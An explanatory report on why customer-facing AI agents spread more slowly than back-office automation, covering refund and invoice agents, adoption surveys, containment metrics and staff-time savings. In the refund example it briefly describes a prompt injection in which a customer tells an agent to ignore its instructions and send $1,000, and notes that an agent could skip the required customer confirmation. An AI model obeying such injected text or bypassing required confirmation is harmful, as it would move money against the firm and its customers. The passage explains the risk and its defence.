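# Why customer-facing AI agents spread more slowly than back-office automation

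## Customer-facing and back-office work, and how the spread of AI is measured

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, using a language model, which reads and writes text, and other programs that the model can call, such as a customer database search or a payment system. Some companies use agents to deal with customers by answering support chats and phone calls, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Others use them for back-office work on invoices, contracts, software code and IT faults. Many observers say that agents are spreading more slowly in customer-facing work than in the back office. They usually attribute this to the kinds of requests customers make, the difficulty of catching mistakes in time, legal liability and customers' distrust.

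Whether those observers are right depends partly on definitions. A customer-facing agent is one whose words or actions reach a customer without an employee approving each one. Back-office automation is AI that works on internal tasks, with output that goes first to employees or to the firm's own systems. A tool that only the support department sees is therefore not customer-facing, even though the department serves customers. Call centres have long called their human employees "agents", but here "agent" always means software, and those employees are called service staff.

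### Scripted chatbots and agents

Automated customer service is much older than language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 paper from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, describes rule-based chatbots as programs that use a decision tree or a list of keywords to trigger preset replies. A phone menu that tells callers to press 2 for billing works the same way. A customer who types "my parcel came broken" into a keyword chatbot gets whatever reply the chatbot's designers attached to "parcel". Scripts are still useful. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, first deal with a chatbot that retrieves their order history and offers solutions from a fixed set.

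OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent only if a language model controls its sequence of steps, which excludes simple chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. The choice of definition affects how many systems count as agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found that 16 had set the sequence of steps in advance. Some of those systems might not count as agents under a strict reading of OpenAI's definition, but they would under Anthropic's.

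### One refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated customers of an imaginary online shop, using a complete rule book written for the shop. The shop is simpler than a real one, but its rules show what an agent has to do before any money moves.

Suppose a customer writes that she wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent first identifies the type of request, since the shop has different rules for returning delivered goods and cancelling orders that have not shipped. It then verifies her identity by requesting her email address, or her name and zip code, and calling a tool that finds the matching account. The rules require this check even when a customer volunteers an account number. The agent then calls another tool to fetch the order and checks its status, because the shop accepts returns only for orders marked "delivered".

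Next the agent tells the customer which order and item it will refund and where the money will go. The rules allow a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds. The agent waits for an explicit yes before it calls the tool that changes the shop's records. The order's status then becomes "return requested", and the shop emails her instructions for sending the bottle back.

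If a request falls outside what its tools allow, the agent transfers the customer to a person, which is called escalation. OpenAI also recommends escalation when the agent has failed several times, for instance to understand what the customer wants, or when the action is risky, such as a large refund.

Software enforces only some of these rules. The shop's tool for exchanges, for example, rejects an order that has not arrived or a payment method missing from the customer's profile. But no code checks that the customer said yes. That rule appears only in the model's instructions, so an agent that skips the question can still complete the return.

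The customer may also be dishonest. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send $1,000 to the sender's account. Service staff would recognize the trick, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as the same kind of text and can mistake one for the other. Developers therefore add separate filters to catch such messages before they reach the refund tool.

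### One invoice

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that handles supplier invoices in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business-management software. When a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, the agent picks up the unread message and creates an entry for the attachment, and an employee reviews both. Text-recognition software then extracts the invoice data, and the agent searches the receiving company's records for the supplier. If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks for help.

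The agent can fill in a record for a new supplier, but the record starts out blocked, and no invoice from that supplier can go through until a person unblocks it. Companies usually approve a new supplier and its bank account by phoning the supplier's finance department, and auditors in many places require the call.

Once the agent has a supplier, it drafts the remaining details, including which account the cost belongs to, partly from that supplier's earlier invoices. It flags the fields that need review and gives its reason for each. An employee corrects and finalises the draft. The purchase invoice is then ready for approval and entry in the accounts, and the company has not yet paid anybody.

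The employee's review matters because, according to Microsoft, the agent does not match invoices to purchase orders or spot anomalies. The amount of review also depends partly on settings, and Microsoft intends to make some of the human steps optional in time. An invoice agent that looks closely supervised today may therefore need much less attention later, even if the task stays the same.

### Agent assist

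A large share of the AI in customer service is agent assist, which fits neither category because it drafts, searches or summarises for service staff who still deal with the customer. On Taobao, customers can move to a person in the same chat window when the chatbot fails. In early 2024 Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 recently hired service staff an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Only the staff could see the suggestions, and they could send them with one click, edit them or ignore them.

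Staff used the suggestions in roughly a fifth of chats, and sent them unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings slightly, but had no detectable effect on whether customers came back with the same problem. The assistant differs from a customer-facing agent only in that an employee must click to send its suggestions, and this difference is small when staff click without reading.

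Surveys often count agent assist as customer service AI because they ask which department uses the technology and seldom ask who reads its output. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), a survey of 3,075 service professionals by a company that sells AI agents, reports a single adoption figure for agentic AI, which covers both software that talks to customers and software that sorts incoming cases or finds information for staff. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the bureau's business survey has asked since November 2025 about AI "in any business function". A shop whose staff use a drafting tool would answer yes, and so would a shop whose AI agent pays refunds unaided.

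### What separates the jobs

Four differences between these kinds of work bear on how quickly each can spread.

| | Refund agent | Agent assist | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output first | The customer | Service staff | An employee in accounts |
| How fast it must come | Within seconds | Within seconds, while the customer waits | Minutes or hours will do |
| Who supplies the input | An outsider | An outsider, with an employee reading along | An outsider, often by way of an employee |
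| Whether the firm can undo it | Hard: it cannot unsend a message, and must ask for a refund back | Easy until the employee sends it | Easy: an employee edits or deletes the draft |

Speed matters because a slow process leaves time for checks. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, only five needed answers in real time. Delay was the main engineering problem for those building voice agents. The other 15 teams could let an agent work for minutes or overnight and use the extra time to get the output right. Interviewees also described starting with their own employees as users, since mistakes there do less harm and a colleague can notice them.

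OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether the firm can reverse the change, and how much money is at stake. Irreversible actions look rare. Anthropic classified nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, giving an email to a customer as its example. Almost half of those calls were for software development, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in customer service.

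The differences are between tasks, and departments handle a mixture of them. An agent that pays suppliers without review can do much more damage than one that tells callers the opening hours. Back-office agents can also receive material from outsiders, including suppliers' invoices and fraudsters' fake ones. Microsoft therefore suggests keeping the agent's mailbox internal, so that employees see each invoice first and can forward the genuine ones. Doing the same for a customer-facing agent would mean having an employee read every chat message first, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

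### Adoption, autonomy and substitution

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and tasks over time, as distinct from what the technology can do. Diffusion can lag far behind capability. For example, Anthropic concluded from its own usage data that people allow agents less independence than the models could handle. Three measures of diffusion come up repeatedly in the debate about agents.

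Adoption measures whether a firm uses agents, or AI more generally, and the result depends heavily on whom the survey counts. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025. They found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI on the job, and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI. All three figures can be accurate, because most firms are tiny and large firms are the most likely to use AI.

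Autonomy is how much agents do without approval, and researchers have measured it in several ways. Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, and 68% of the deployed systems in their survey took at most ten. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way. The denominator matters in such percentages. Salesforce reports that AI works alone in 40% of the case resolutions it takes part in, which would be 20% of all resolutions at a firm where AI takes part in half of them.

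Substitution, the amount of staff time that agents replace, can lag far behind adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census survey to show that 66% of American firms with AI use it only to help people with their tasks. It found AI-related falls in employment in just 2% of firms.

An invented furniture retailer shows how this happens. Its 50 service staff handle 40,000 contacts a month at eight minutes each, or about 5,300 hours of work. The retailer puts an agent on its website that answers questions about delivery dates by itself and prepares refunds for an employee to approve. Checking a prepared refund takes the employee as long as preparing one did. The retailer counts as an adopter, the same as a firm that has closed its call centre. It scores low on autonomy because the agent completes only 2,000 of the 40,000 contacts alone, or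 5%. Those contacts are delivery questions that take two minutes each, so the agent takes over about 67 hours of work a month. Staff spend 50 hours a month reading its transcripts and correcting its instructions, which leaves a net saving of about 17 hours, or 0.3% of the total.

A firm with no customer-facing agent could save far more staff time than the furniture retailer. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support staff whose employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. At that rate, the same workload takes about 13% fewer hours, although the assistant never dealt with a customer alone.

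### Containment and resolution

Two of the statistics used to measure autonomy in customer service are easy to confuse. The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share of contacts in which the problem was solved.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 chats in a month and escalates 3,000 of them to service staff. The other 7,000 end without reaching staff, so the containment rate is 70%. Of those 7,000 customers, 4,000 get what they need, 1,800 come back within three days with the same problem, and 1,200 give up. The agent has resolved 4,000 of its 10,000 chats, or 40%.

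In practice a firm cannot easily tell a satisfied customer from one who gave up. Alibaba counts an issue as resolved if the customer does not return with it within three days. By that test, the 1,200 customers who gave up count as successes, and the agent's resolution rate rises to 52%. A vendor that divided the 4,000 solved cases by the 7,000 contained ones would report 57%. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, a guide for buyers, warns that vendors have no standard way of measuring resolution, and that the cases they say AI "handled" can include those it attempted and then passed to a person. A vendor counting this way could say that the agent in the example handled all 10,000 cases.

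Vendors have begun to criticise containment. Lazzaro (2026), in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate*, written for the agent vendor Ada, objects that it shows only whether customers stay in the automated conversation. Ada promotes a resolution rate instead, which is better in principle but still lets the vendor define success.

Human staff also leave many requests unresolved. In the Alibaba data, customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats with service staff. An agent's 40% or 70% therefore means little until the firm has measured its staff in the same way on similar requests. Returning customers also inflate the amount of work an agent appears to do, since each of the 1,800 who come back in the example starts a new chat.

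## What surveys say about which kind is ahead

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the claim that customer-facing agents lag behind back-office automation. Customer service trails IT and software development in the use of agents but is ahead of finance and human resources, at least when agent assist is counted as customer service. Firms also report AI-related staff cuts in customer service at least as often as in back-office departments. None of the main surveys compares how much freedom firms give each kind of agent.

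Few surveys include the same question for both customer-facing and back-office departments. Most also have a sponsor that sells AI, advice about AI or the infrastructure around it, so readers need to know the sponsor's business and the exact question to interpret a headline percentage.

### Who uses the agents that developers have built

Pan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, because they asked developers who the main users of their agents were. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 respondents who described a system in production or pilot use. Most of the team work at American universities, and others work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The funders include Accenture, Amazon, Google and SAP, which all sell AI products or services.

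Every question was optional, and 67 respondents answered the one about users. The main users were employees for 52% of the systems, outside customers for 40%, and other software for the remaining 8%.

Of the 67 systems, 35 were for employees, 27 were for customers and 5 fell in the remaining category. Even in a random sample, that eight-system gap could reflect anything from a 35-percentage-point lead for employees to an 11-point lead for customers. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and social networks. They ask readers not to treat the results as "fixed prevalence estimates". They also counted only systems that had reached at least a pilot, so customer-facing agents that firms abandoned earlier do not appear.

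"Outside customers" include more than the people who contact a shop or an airline. A nurse who uses an insurance-approval agent bought by her hospital is an outside customer of the company that built it, but she is doing back-office work. Pan and colleagues note that even the agents built for outsiders usually help experts who check the output. The true share of customer-facing agents is therefore probably below 40%.

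The interviews are more informative than the percentages. Teams first deployed agents for their own employees and placed especially tight restrictions on agents that faced outsiders. They limited these agents to particular collections of documents, fixed the order of their actions and required human approval at critical steps. These agents also tended to have the longest instructions, because developers had to include so many safeguards.

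Another reason internal tasks are attractive is that employees can wait longer for a response than a customer on the phone can. Of the 53 systems for which developers gave a tolerable response time, 66% could take minutes or longer. Interviewees said that an agent that needs five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the job to a colleague.

Agents generally had little autonomy. In 47% of 60 systems, the agent took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. This figure combines agents for employees with agents for customers, so it doesn't show which kind has more autonomy. The evidence that customer-facing agents have less comes from the interviews, which describe what some careful teams did in 2025. The interviews are better evidence that firms start with internal agents and then move to customer-facing ones than of how far behind customer-facing agents are.

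### Surveys that put customer service first

Other surveys point the opposite way. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, customer service was the most common primary use of agents, at 26.5%, compared with 24.4% for research and data analysis and 18% for internal workflow automation. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, ran the public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025. It received 1,340 responses and asked each respondent to name one primary use.

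LangChain interprets the result as a shift towards putting agents directly in front of customers. The survey question can't establish this, because the answers may include agent assist. The two mainly internal categories also add up to 42.4%, well above customer service, but each looks smaller because internal work is split into several options.

The respondents are also an unusual group. About 63% work in technology, and about half come from firms with fewer than 100 people. Among companies with more than 10,000 employees the order reverses, with internal productivity at 26.8% and customer service at 24.7%. But those companies supplied only 9% of the responses, about 120 people, so the lead amounts to two or three respondents.

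Salesforce reports the fastest growth. Between 9 March and 4 April 2026, it surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries, who were recruited through outside panels and did not know who was paying for the survey. Of these, 66% said their organization used agentic AI, up from 39% in April and May 2025. Of the organizations with agents, 77% used them both with customers and internally.

These two percentages imply that neither kind of agent can be more than about 15 points ahead within service departments. If 66% of service organizations have agents and 77% of those use both kinds, then about 51% of all service organizations use both. Another 15% use only one kind, and Salesforce does not report which. The share with customer-facing agents is therefore between 51% and 66%, and so is the share with internal ones.

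Salesforce sells Agentforce, an agent platform for customer service, so it benefits if companies think most of their competitors have already bought one. Hiding the sponsor's name reduced the bias from respondents trying to please Salesforce. But the question was so broad that a firm with a small trial could give the same answer as a firm whose agents handle most of its chats. Every respondent works in service, so the survey has no figure for finance or IT to compare with the 66%.

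### How far the answer depends on the question

Adobe, which sells marketing and customer-experience software, asked a more demanding question in its 2026 survey of 3,000 executives and practitioners and got a much lower number. Nicastro, in *Agentic Customer Experience Ambition Is Rising*, reports that 16% of their organizations had embedded agents for customer support throughout the organization. In most of the workflows Adobe asked about, the majority had no active use of agents, and fewer than a quarter were running limited pilots.

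Salesforce's 66% and Adobe's 16% can both be accurate, because having an agent somewhere in a department is much easier than making agents part of normal work across a company. Among Adobe's respondents, 78% expected agents to handle at least half of customer support interactions within 18 months, although only 31% had set up a way to measure what agents achieve.

Roland Berger's studies show most clearly how much definitions matter. The consultancy, which advises companies on AI in customer service, worked with the research company Potloc on *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), surveying more than 550 customer service decision-makers in Europe, Asia and the Americas between November 2025 and March 2026. Only 54% said they used AI in customer service, compared with around 95% in the previous year's study.

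Two-fifths of these departments probably did not remove their AI within a year. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service* (2026), a summary from July, attributes the fall to a better understanding of what AI in customer service involves, with managers no longer counting tools that were closer to traditional automation. A company with a phone menu that recognizes spoken words might have reported using AI in the first survey but not in the second, without changing anything.

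Another reason, according to the full study, is that some firms ended pilots because the savings were small or the system was hard to expand. The two surveys had no respondents in common, so the data cannot separate the effect of these ended pilots from that of the change in definitions. Other answers suggest that ambition did fall. The share of firms planning almost complete automation of customer service dropped from 36% to 17%, and the share of respondents who thought technology could take over most requests dropped from 40% to 22%. A change in how broadly respondents defined "AI" would not obviously produce those declines.

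Over roughly the same period, Salesforce's figure for agents rose by 27 points. Changes in wording and in respondents' understanding can evidently shift a headline number by more than any gap these surveys find between customer service and the back office. Comparisons within a survey are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

Of the 54% in Roland Berger's study, 44% use AI to support service staff, 39% offer customers self-service through chatbots or voicebots, and 17% run fully autonomous service. These shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the study sorts each firm by its main type of AI. If so, about 9% of all respondents have fully autonomous service. In China, by contrast, fully autonomous service is the most common type, at 35%.

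The same firms' uses show that some kinds of customer contact are easier to automate than others. About 57% send automated status updates and 53% automate written messages to customers, but only 35% have AI that speaks to customers.

### Shutdowns

Sinch, which sells messaging and calling infrastructure to companies, surveyed more than 2,500 leaders. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent because of a governance failure. The leading causes were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of records for auditors to check (16%).

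In the 74% figure, a company that withdraws one of its ten agents counts the same as a company that gives up on agents altogether, so it isn't a failure rate for agents. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had agents in operation, and 98% were increasing their investment in AI. Since 74% is more than the share with agents running, either it covers only firms that had deployed an agent, or some firms had withdrawn the only one they had.

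Among companies that considered their safeguards fully mature, an even higher share, 81%, reported withdrawing an agent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures sooner. These companies may also have run more agents for longer, and so had more opportunities to withdraw one. Sinch has a commercial reason to stress the problem, as its chief product officer argues that communications infrastructure should supply many of the safety systems that engineers now build themselves.

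The 74% figure doesn't show that customer-facing agents fail more often than internal ones, because no survey of similar size has measured how often finance or IT departments withdraw agents. A failed invoice agent may also disappear without anyone outside the accounts team noticing.

### The same question across departments

McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, runs one of the few surveys that ask about every department in the same way. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries, collected between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Respondents whose organizations regularly used AI in a department said how far the organization had got with agents there. McKinsey defined agents as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

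Of all organizations, 12% had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Service operations, the department closest to customer service, followed at 9%. Human resources was at 7%, and corporate finance, risk and legal work, and supply chain management were each at 5%.

Whether customer service lags therefore depends on which part of the back office it is compared with. In McKinsey's figures, the share of organizations scaling agents is three points lower in service operations than in IT, and seven points lower in corporate finance than in IT. Observers who say back-office automation is ahead often have coding and IT support in mind, and they are right about those. But finance, the textbook example of back-office work, is behind service operations.

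The original claim is still defensible, because McKinsey's service category does not separate agents that talk to customers from agents that help staff, and Roland Berger's data suggest that the second type is very common. If 44% of the organizations scaling agents in service operations used them only to assist staff, the customer-facing share would fall from 9% to about 5%, level with corporate finance. This is a rough illustration, since Roland Berger asked about AI in general and surveyed different firms. But it shows that excluding agents that only assist staff could erase customer service's lead over finance, and would put it further behind IT.

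The U.S. Census Bureau has no product to sell, and its sample is far larger. About 117,000 businesses answered its supplementary questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms with AI most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, an analysis of the Census data by a loan-comparison website, covers more departments, but only for firms that planned to use AI in the next six months. Of these firms, 47.3% intended to use it in IT, 40.0% in customer service, 36.5% in finance and accounting and 21.6% in human resources. Customer service ranks below IT and above finance and human resources, as it does in McKinsey's survey, although the two surveys rank finance and human resources differently.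 However, the Census question covers any kind of AI, and 85% of these firms use generative AI for writing and editing, its most common task, so many of the 40.0% may only intend to use AI to help write emails.

Some of the apparent growth in back-office AI use in the Census data may come from a change in the survey question. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". A restaurant that used AI only to do its accounts could reasonably have answered no to that question, but would answer yes under the current wording.

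Small businesses show almost no gap between customer-facing and back-office uses of AI. Intuit surveyed small and midsize firms for its *2026 AI Impact Report*. Among American businesses using AI, 37% used it for customer service and 35% for bookkeeping, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports. Intuit makes the accounting software QuickBooks, so it would have an interest in a higher bookkeeping figure.

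Records of how people use AI products don't depend on respondents' definitions, but they measure something different from what surveys measure. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports how many employees of its business customers use Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, each week. Between February and August 2026, that number grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering.

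These growth rates are reported without starting levels, so they don't show which departments gained the most users. If a company's lawyers went from 10 users to 1,080 while its engineers went from 10,000 to 50,000, the engineers would have gained about 37 times as many new users. The figures also leave out customer-facing agents, because they count employees using a product, not customers who chat with, say, an airline's agent. The data do suggest that agents for employees are now spreading quickly beyond software, in departments where McKinsey still found few organizations scaling them.

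Anthropic's classification of its customers' tool calls, in which almost half served software development, has a similar weakness as a guide to how widely agents have spread. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times to fix one bug, while an agent answering a question about a delivery may call one or two, so counting calls makes software work look larger than counting tasks or users would.

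### Staff cuts

Staff cuts due to AI in customer service would suggest that customer-facing agents are not far behind. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and 20% said they had reduced service staff because of AI (Gartner, 2025). Another 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customer contacts.

About a year later the figure had barely moved. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* that 21% of the 275 leaders in a Gartner survey had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Chance alone could produce a difference of six or seven points between samples of this size, so Gartner's surveys provide no evidence that cuts became more common. But Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that they had increased spending on AI by 38%, while their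 total budgets rose by only 2%.

The average cut applies only to the firms that made one. If the other 79% made none, the average across all surveyed organizations is about 3.5% of service staff over 18 months, counting each organization equally. This may understate the effect on jobs, because 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving service staff to other parts of the business. A department with a hiring freeze shrinks as people leave, and its manager may not describe that as a cut caused by AI. But 7% of leaders had already rehired people after earlier cuts.

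Gartner (2026) reported in April that 31% of service leaders had made AI-related layoffs or planned to by the end of March 2027, while 85% were giving their service staff wider responsibilities.

In McKinsey's survey, 24% of organizations that use AI reported that it had reduced the number of employees in service operations over the past year, compared with 22% for human resources, 21% for IT and 15% for corporate finance. The gap with IT is too small to mean much, but the gap with finance is substantial, so customer service is not behind on this measure.

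In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents predicted a reduction in service operations over the following year, but only 24% reported one in 2026. The share predicting a reduction for the next year has since risen to 44%.

Costs show a similar pattern. About 38% of organizations using AI in service operations said it had lowered costs there, compared with about 28% for IT, even though more organizations are scaling agents in IT. This may be because call centre managers can count the work in their queue and turn saved time into fewer shifts, while IT departments usually have a backlog to spend the saved time on.

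Roland Berger found that about a quarter of customer service departments with AI had cut staff because of it, but did not say which type of AI they used. These cuts do not prove that customer-facing agents are replacing people, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI assisting human agents also saves staff time. The surveys measure how much AI has replaced staff in customer service as a whole, so the share due to customer-facing agents is unknown.

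### Where the claim holds

Customer-facing agents have spread more slowly than AI in IT and software development. It is doubtful that they have spread more slowly than AI in finance or human resources, because customer service is ahead of those departments in McKinsey's survey and the Census data, though its lead may be due only to agent assist. The surveys also don't show that customer-facing agents are slower to replace workers, since customer service departments report AI-related cuts at least as often as back-office ones.

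The claim that customer-facing agents lag behind back-office ones is most plausible for autonomy, but the evidence there is also the thinnest. Fully autonomous customer service is rare in Roland Berger's study, and developers told Pan and colleagues that they restrict agents for outsiders more tightly than agents for employees. But back-office agents may depend just as much on human approval, as Microsoft's invoice agent does, and no survey has measured how many invoices or IT tickets agents complete alone. The evidence suggests that firms tend to release agents to employees first and give customer-facing ones less freedom, but there is no reliable estimate of how large the difference is.

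In the table, customer service includes agent assist where a survey did not separate the two, and an empty cell means the survey has no matching figure.

| Measure | Customer service | Back office | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: organizations scaling agents | 9% (service operations) | IT 12%, software engineering 10%, human resources 7%, corporate finance 5% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Adoption: deployed agents, by main user | 40% (outside customers) | 52% (employees) | Pan and colleagues |
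| Adoption: department named by US firms planning to use AI | 40.0% | IT 47.3%, finance and accounting 36.5%, human resources 21.6% | LendingTree |
| Adoption: agents embedded across the organization | 16% | | Nicastro |
| Autonomy: AI-using departments with fully autonomous service | 17% | | Roland Berger |
| Autonomy: case resolutions involving AI that it completes alone | 40% | | Salesforce |
| Substitution: AI-using organizations reporting AI-related staff reductions, past year | 24% (service operations) | Human resources 22%, IT 21%, corporate finance 15% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
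| Substitution: organizations that have cut service staff because of AI | 21% | | Gibson |

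## Which customer requests get automated, and what is left for people

Agents tend to take over the customer requests that needed the least work, which is one reason service departments with agents have cut relatively few jobs. Telling a customer where a parcel is takes one fact from one system, and nobody has to make a decision. A customer whose wedding dress arrived torn two days before the wedding can get a refund under the shop's policy, but she still needs a dress. Someone has to call the warehouse, find a courier and decide whether the shop will pay for the delivery, all while dealing with a customer who may be in tears.

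Customer requests differ in how long they take, whether written policy settles them, how many systems they involve and how upset the customer is. These features often go together, so the requests an agent can handle most safely are usually short. The cosmetics company L'Oréal uses an agent to answer questions about orders on its YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites. According to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the agent verifies the shopper's identity, looks up live tracking data and answers in wording the company has approved in advance. L'Oréal aims to automate 60% of order-status requests, which would leave staff 40% of even these simple requests.

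### Share of contacts and share of work

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests, and staff spend five minutes on each of 650 and 15 minutes on each of the other 350. The short requests take 3,250 minutes and the long ones 5,250, for a total of 8,500. If an AI agent resolves all the short requests, it handles 65% of the requests but saves only 38% of the staff time.

Some of those customers will call again. If a tenth of the 650 do, and each call takes 15 minutes because staff also have to find out what the agent did, the 65 calls take 975 minutes. The saving falls to 2,275 minutes, or 27%.

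The general formula for the share of staff time saved is

a × (s − r × L) / m

where a is the share of contacts the agent takes, s is the minutes staff used to spend on each of them, r is the share that come back, L is the length of a returning call, and m is the average length of all requests. In the example this gives 0.65 × (5 − 0.1 × 15) / 8.5, or 0.27. The saving disappears if a third of the automated requests come back, since one 15-minute call cancels out three five-minute ones. Customers also return after dealing with staff, so r should count only the extra returns that the agent causes.

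When a company such as Klarna, the Swedish payments firm, announces that AI handles two-thirds of its chats, that figure corresponds to the 65% in this example. The saving in staff time could be much smaller.

Airbnb's results fit this pattern. CXM's *Airbnb Claims "Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel"* reports that its assistant resolved about a third of customer issues without staff in the last quarter of 2025 and over 40% in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) puts the share at 45% by August. Chief executive Brian Chesky cited a 10% fall in cost per booking over the year to the first quarter as evidence of the tool's success. Task mix is only one possible reason the fall was so much smaller than the share of issues resolved. The assistant may already have resolved some issues a year earlier, Airbnb has to pay for the AI, and its cost per booking may include expenses unrelated to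 customer service.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, saw something similar without AI agents. It steered people with simple questions to its website and app, and tried to keep its phone lines mainly for complex ones. *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that HMRC's advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022–23 than in 2019–20. But the average call length rose by 21%, from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, so the total time advisers spent on calls fell by only 6%.

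The auditors could not attribute all of the increase to harder questions. Advisers may have become less efficient, and callers who finally got through may have raised several issues at once. Total call time fell much further in 2023–24, from 4.7 million hours to an estimated 4.1 million, but HMRC was also restricting access to its phone lines that year.

HMRC also estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 resulted from its own failures and delays, customers chasing progress, or customers' mistakes. An AI agent could answer many of these calls, but a firm that fixed the causes would not need to answer them.

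### What happens when the agent gives up

The calculation above covers only cases where the agent succeeds or the customer calls back later. Often the agent fails during the conversation, and service staff take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a randomized trial on Taobao. For 17 days in August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of 647 service staff an agent that dealt with customers directly, while the other 345 worked as before. Sorting software classified only 5.8% of the chats in the study as standardized enough for the agent to attempt. The rest needed a person.

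The agent attempted 11,069 chats, each supervised by a staff member, and finished 35% of them without help. Monitoring software detected that the agent couldn't handle the request in 44% of the chats and that the customer was frustrated or doubtful in 9%. In the remaining 12%, the supervisor stepped in first. If an agent can attempt 5.8% of all chats and finishes 35% of those, it completes about 2% of all chats alone.

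Chats that the agent finished alone took about half as long as similar chats with staff. Escalated chats took longer than similar ones that staff had handled from the start: about 10% longer if the supervisor stepped in early, 21% longer if the request was too difficult, and 50% longer if the customer was frustrated. (These figures are converted from Wang and colleagues' estimates for the logarithm of chat length.) The agent handled the first part of each escalated chat, so the extra minutes were not all work for staff. But staff still needed more than five exchanges with the customer after taking over, compared with an average of about seven for all chats in the study, so a failed attempt probably saved them little work.

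Customers whom the agent had frustrated were also harder for staff to help. They were six percentage points more likely to contact Alibaba again about the same problem than similar customers who had dealt only with staff, and their ratings were almost a full point lower on a five-point scale. Staff who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought the conversation was beyond saving.

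Across all chats, the agent cut average length by 3.2%. More than half of this reduction probably came from chats the agent was not involved in, which became 1.8% shorter. Staff with an agent switched between conversations less often, and customers in those chats rated them slightly higher.

The 2% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because models have improved greatly since 2024 and Taobao's scripted chatbot had handled many of the easiest requests before any reached the agent. The vendor Fin publishes an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers, rising by about 1% a month, according to its competitor Fini. Fin's figure depends on its own definition of a resolution, but Airbnb's rising share also suggests that agents are taking on harder requests. As they do, s in the formula rises, and each additional contact they take saves more staff time.

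### Helping staff with the whole queue

Many firms use AI mainly to help their staff. TELUS Digital's *Deployed but Not Optimized* (2026) reports an early 2026 survey of 815 executives in charge of contact centres. Staff assisted by AI were the most common approach in all six kinds of work it covered, ahead of fully autonomous agents. The share ranged from 51% for billing to 61% for technical support and customer retention. Respondents could choose several approaches, so many of these firms may use agents too. The survey's definition of assistance was probably loose, because only 38% of the firms had AI that finds information for staff in real time. TELUS Digital also sells customer service technology and advice on using it.

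Agent assist can help with every request, including the 15-minute ones, and the firm doesn't have to decide in advance which requests are safe to automate. An assistant as effective as the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which saved about 13% of staff time, would save about 1,100 minutes in the example of 1,000 requests. A customer-facing agent that resolved half of the short requests, with a tenth of those customers coming back, would save about the same, but it would have to take over about a third of all contacts to do so.

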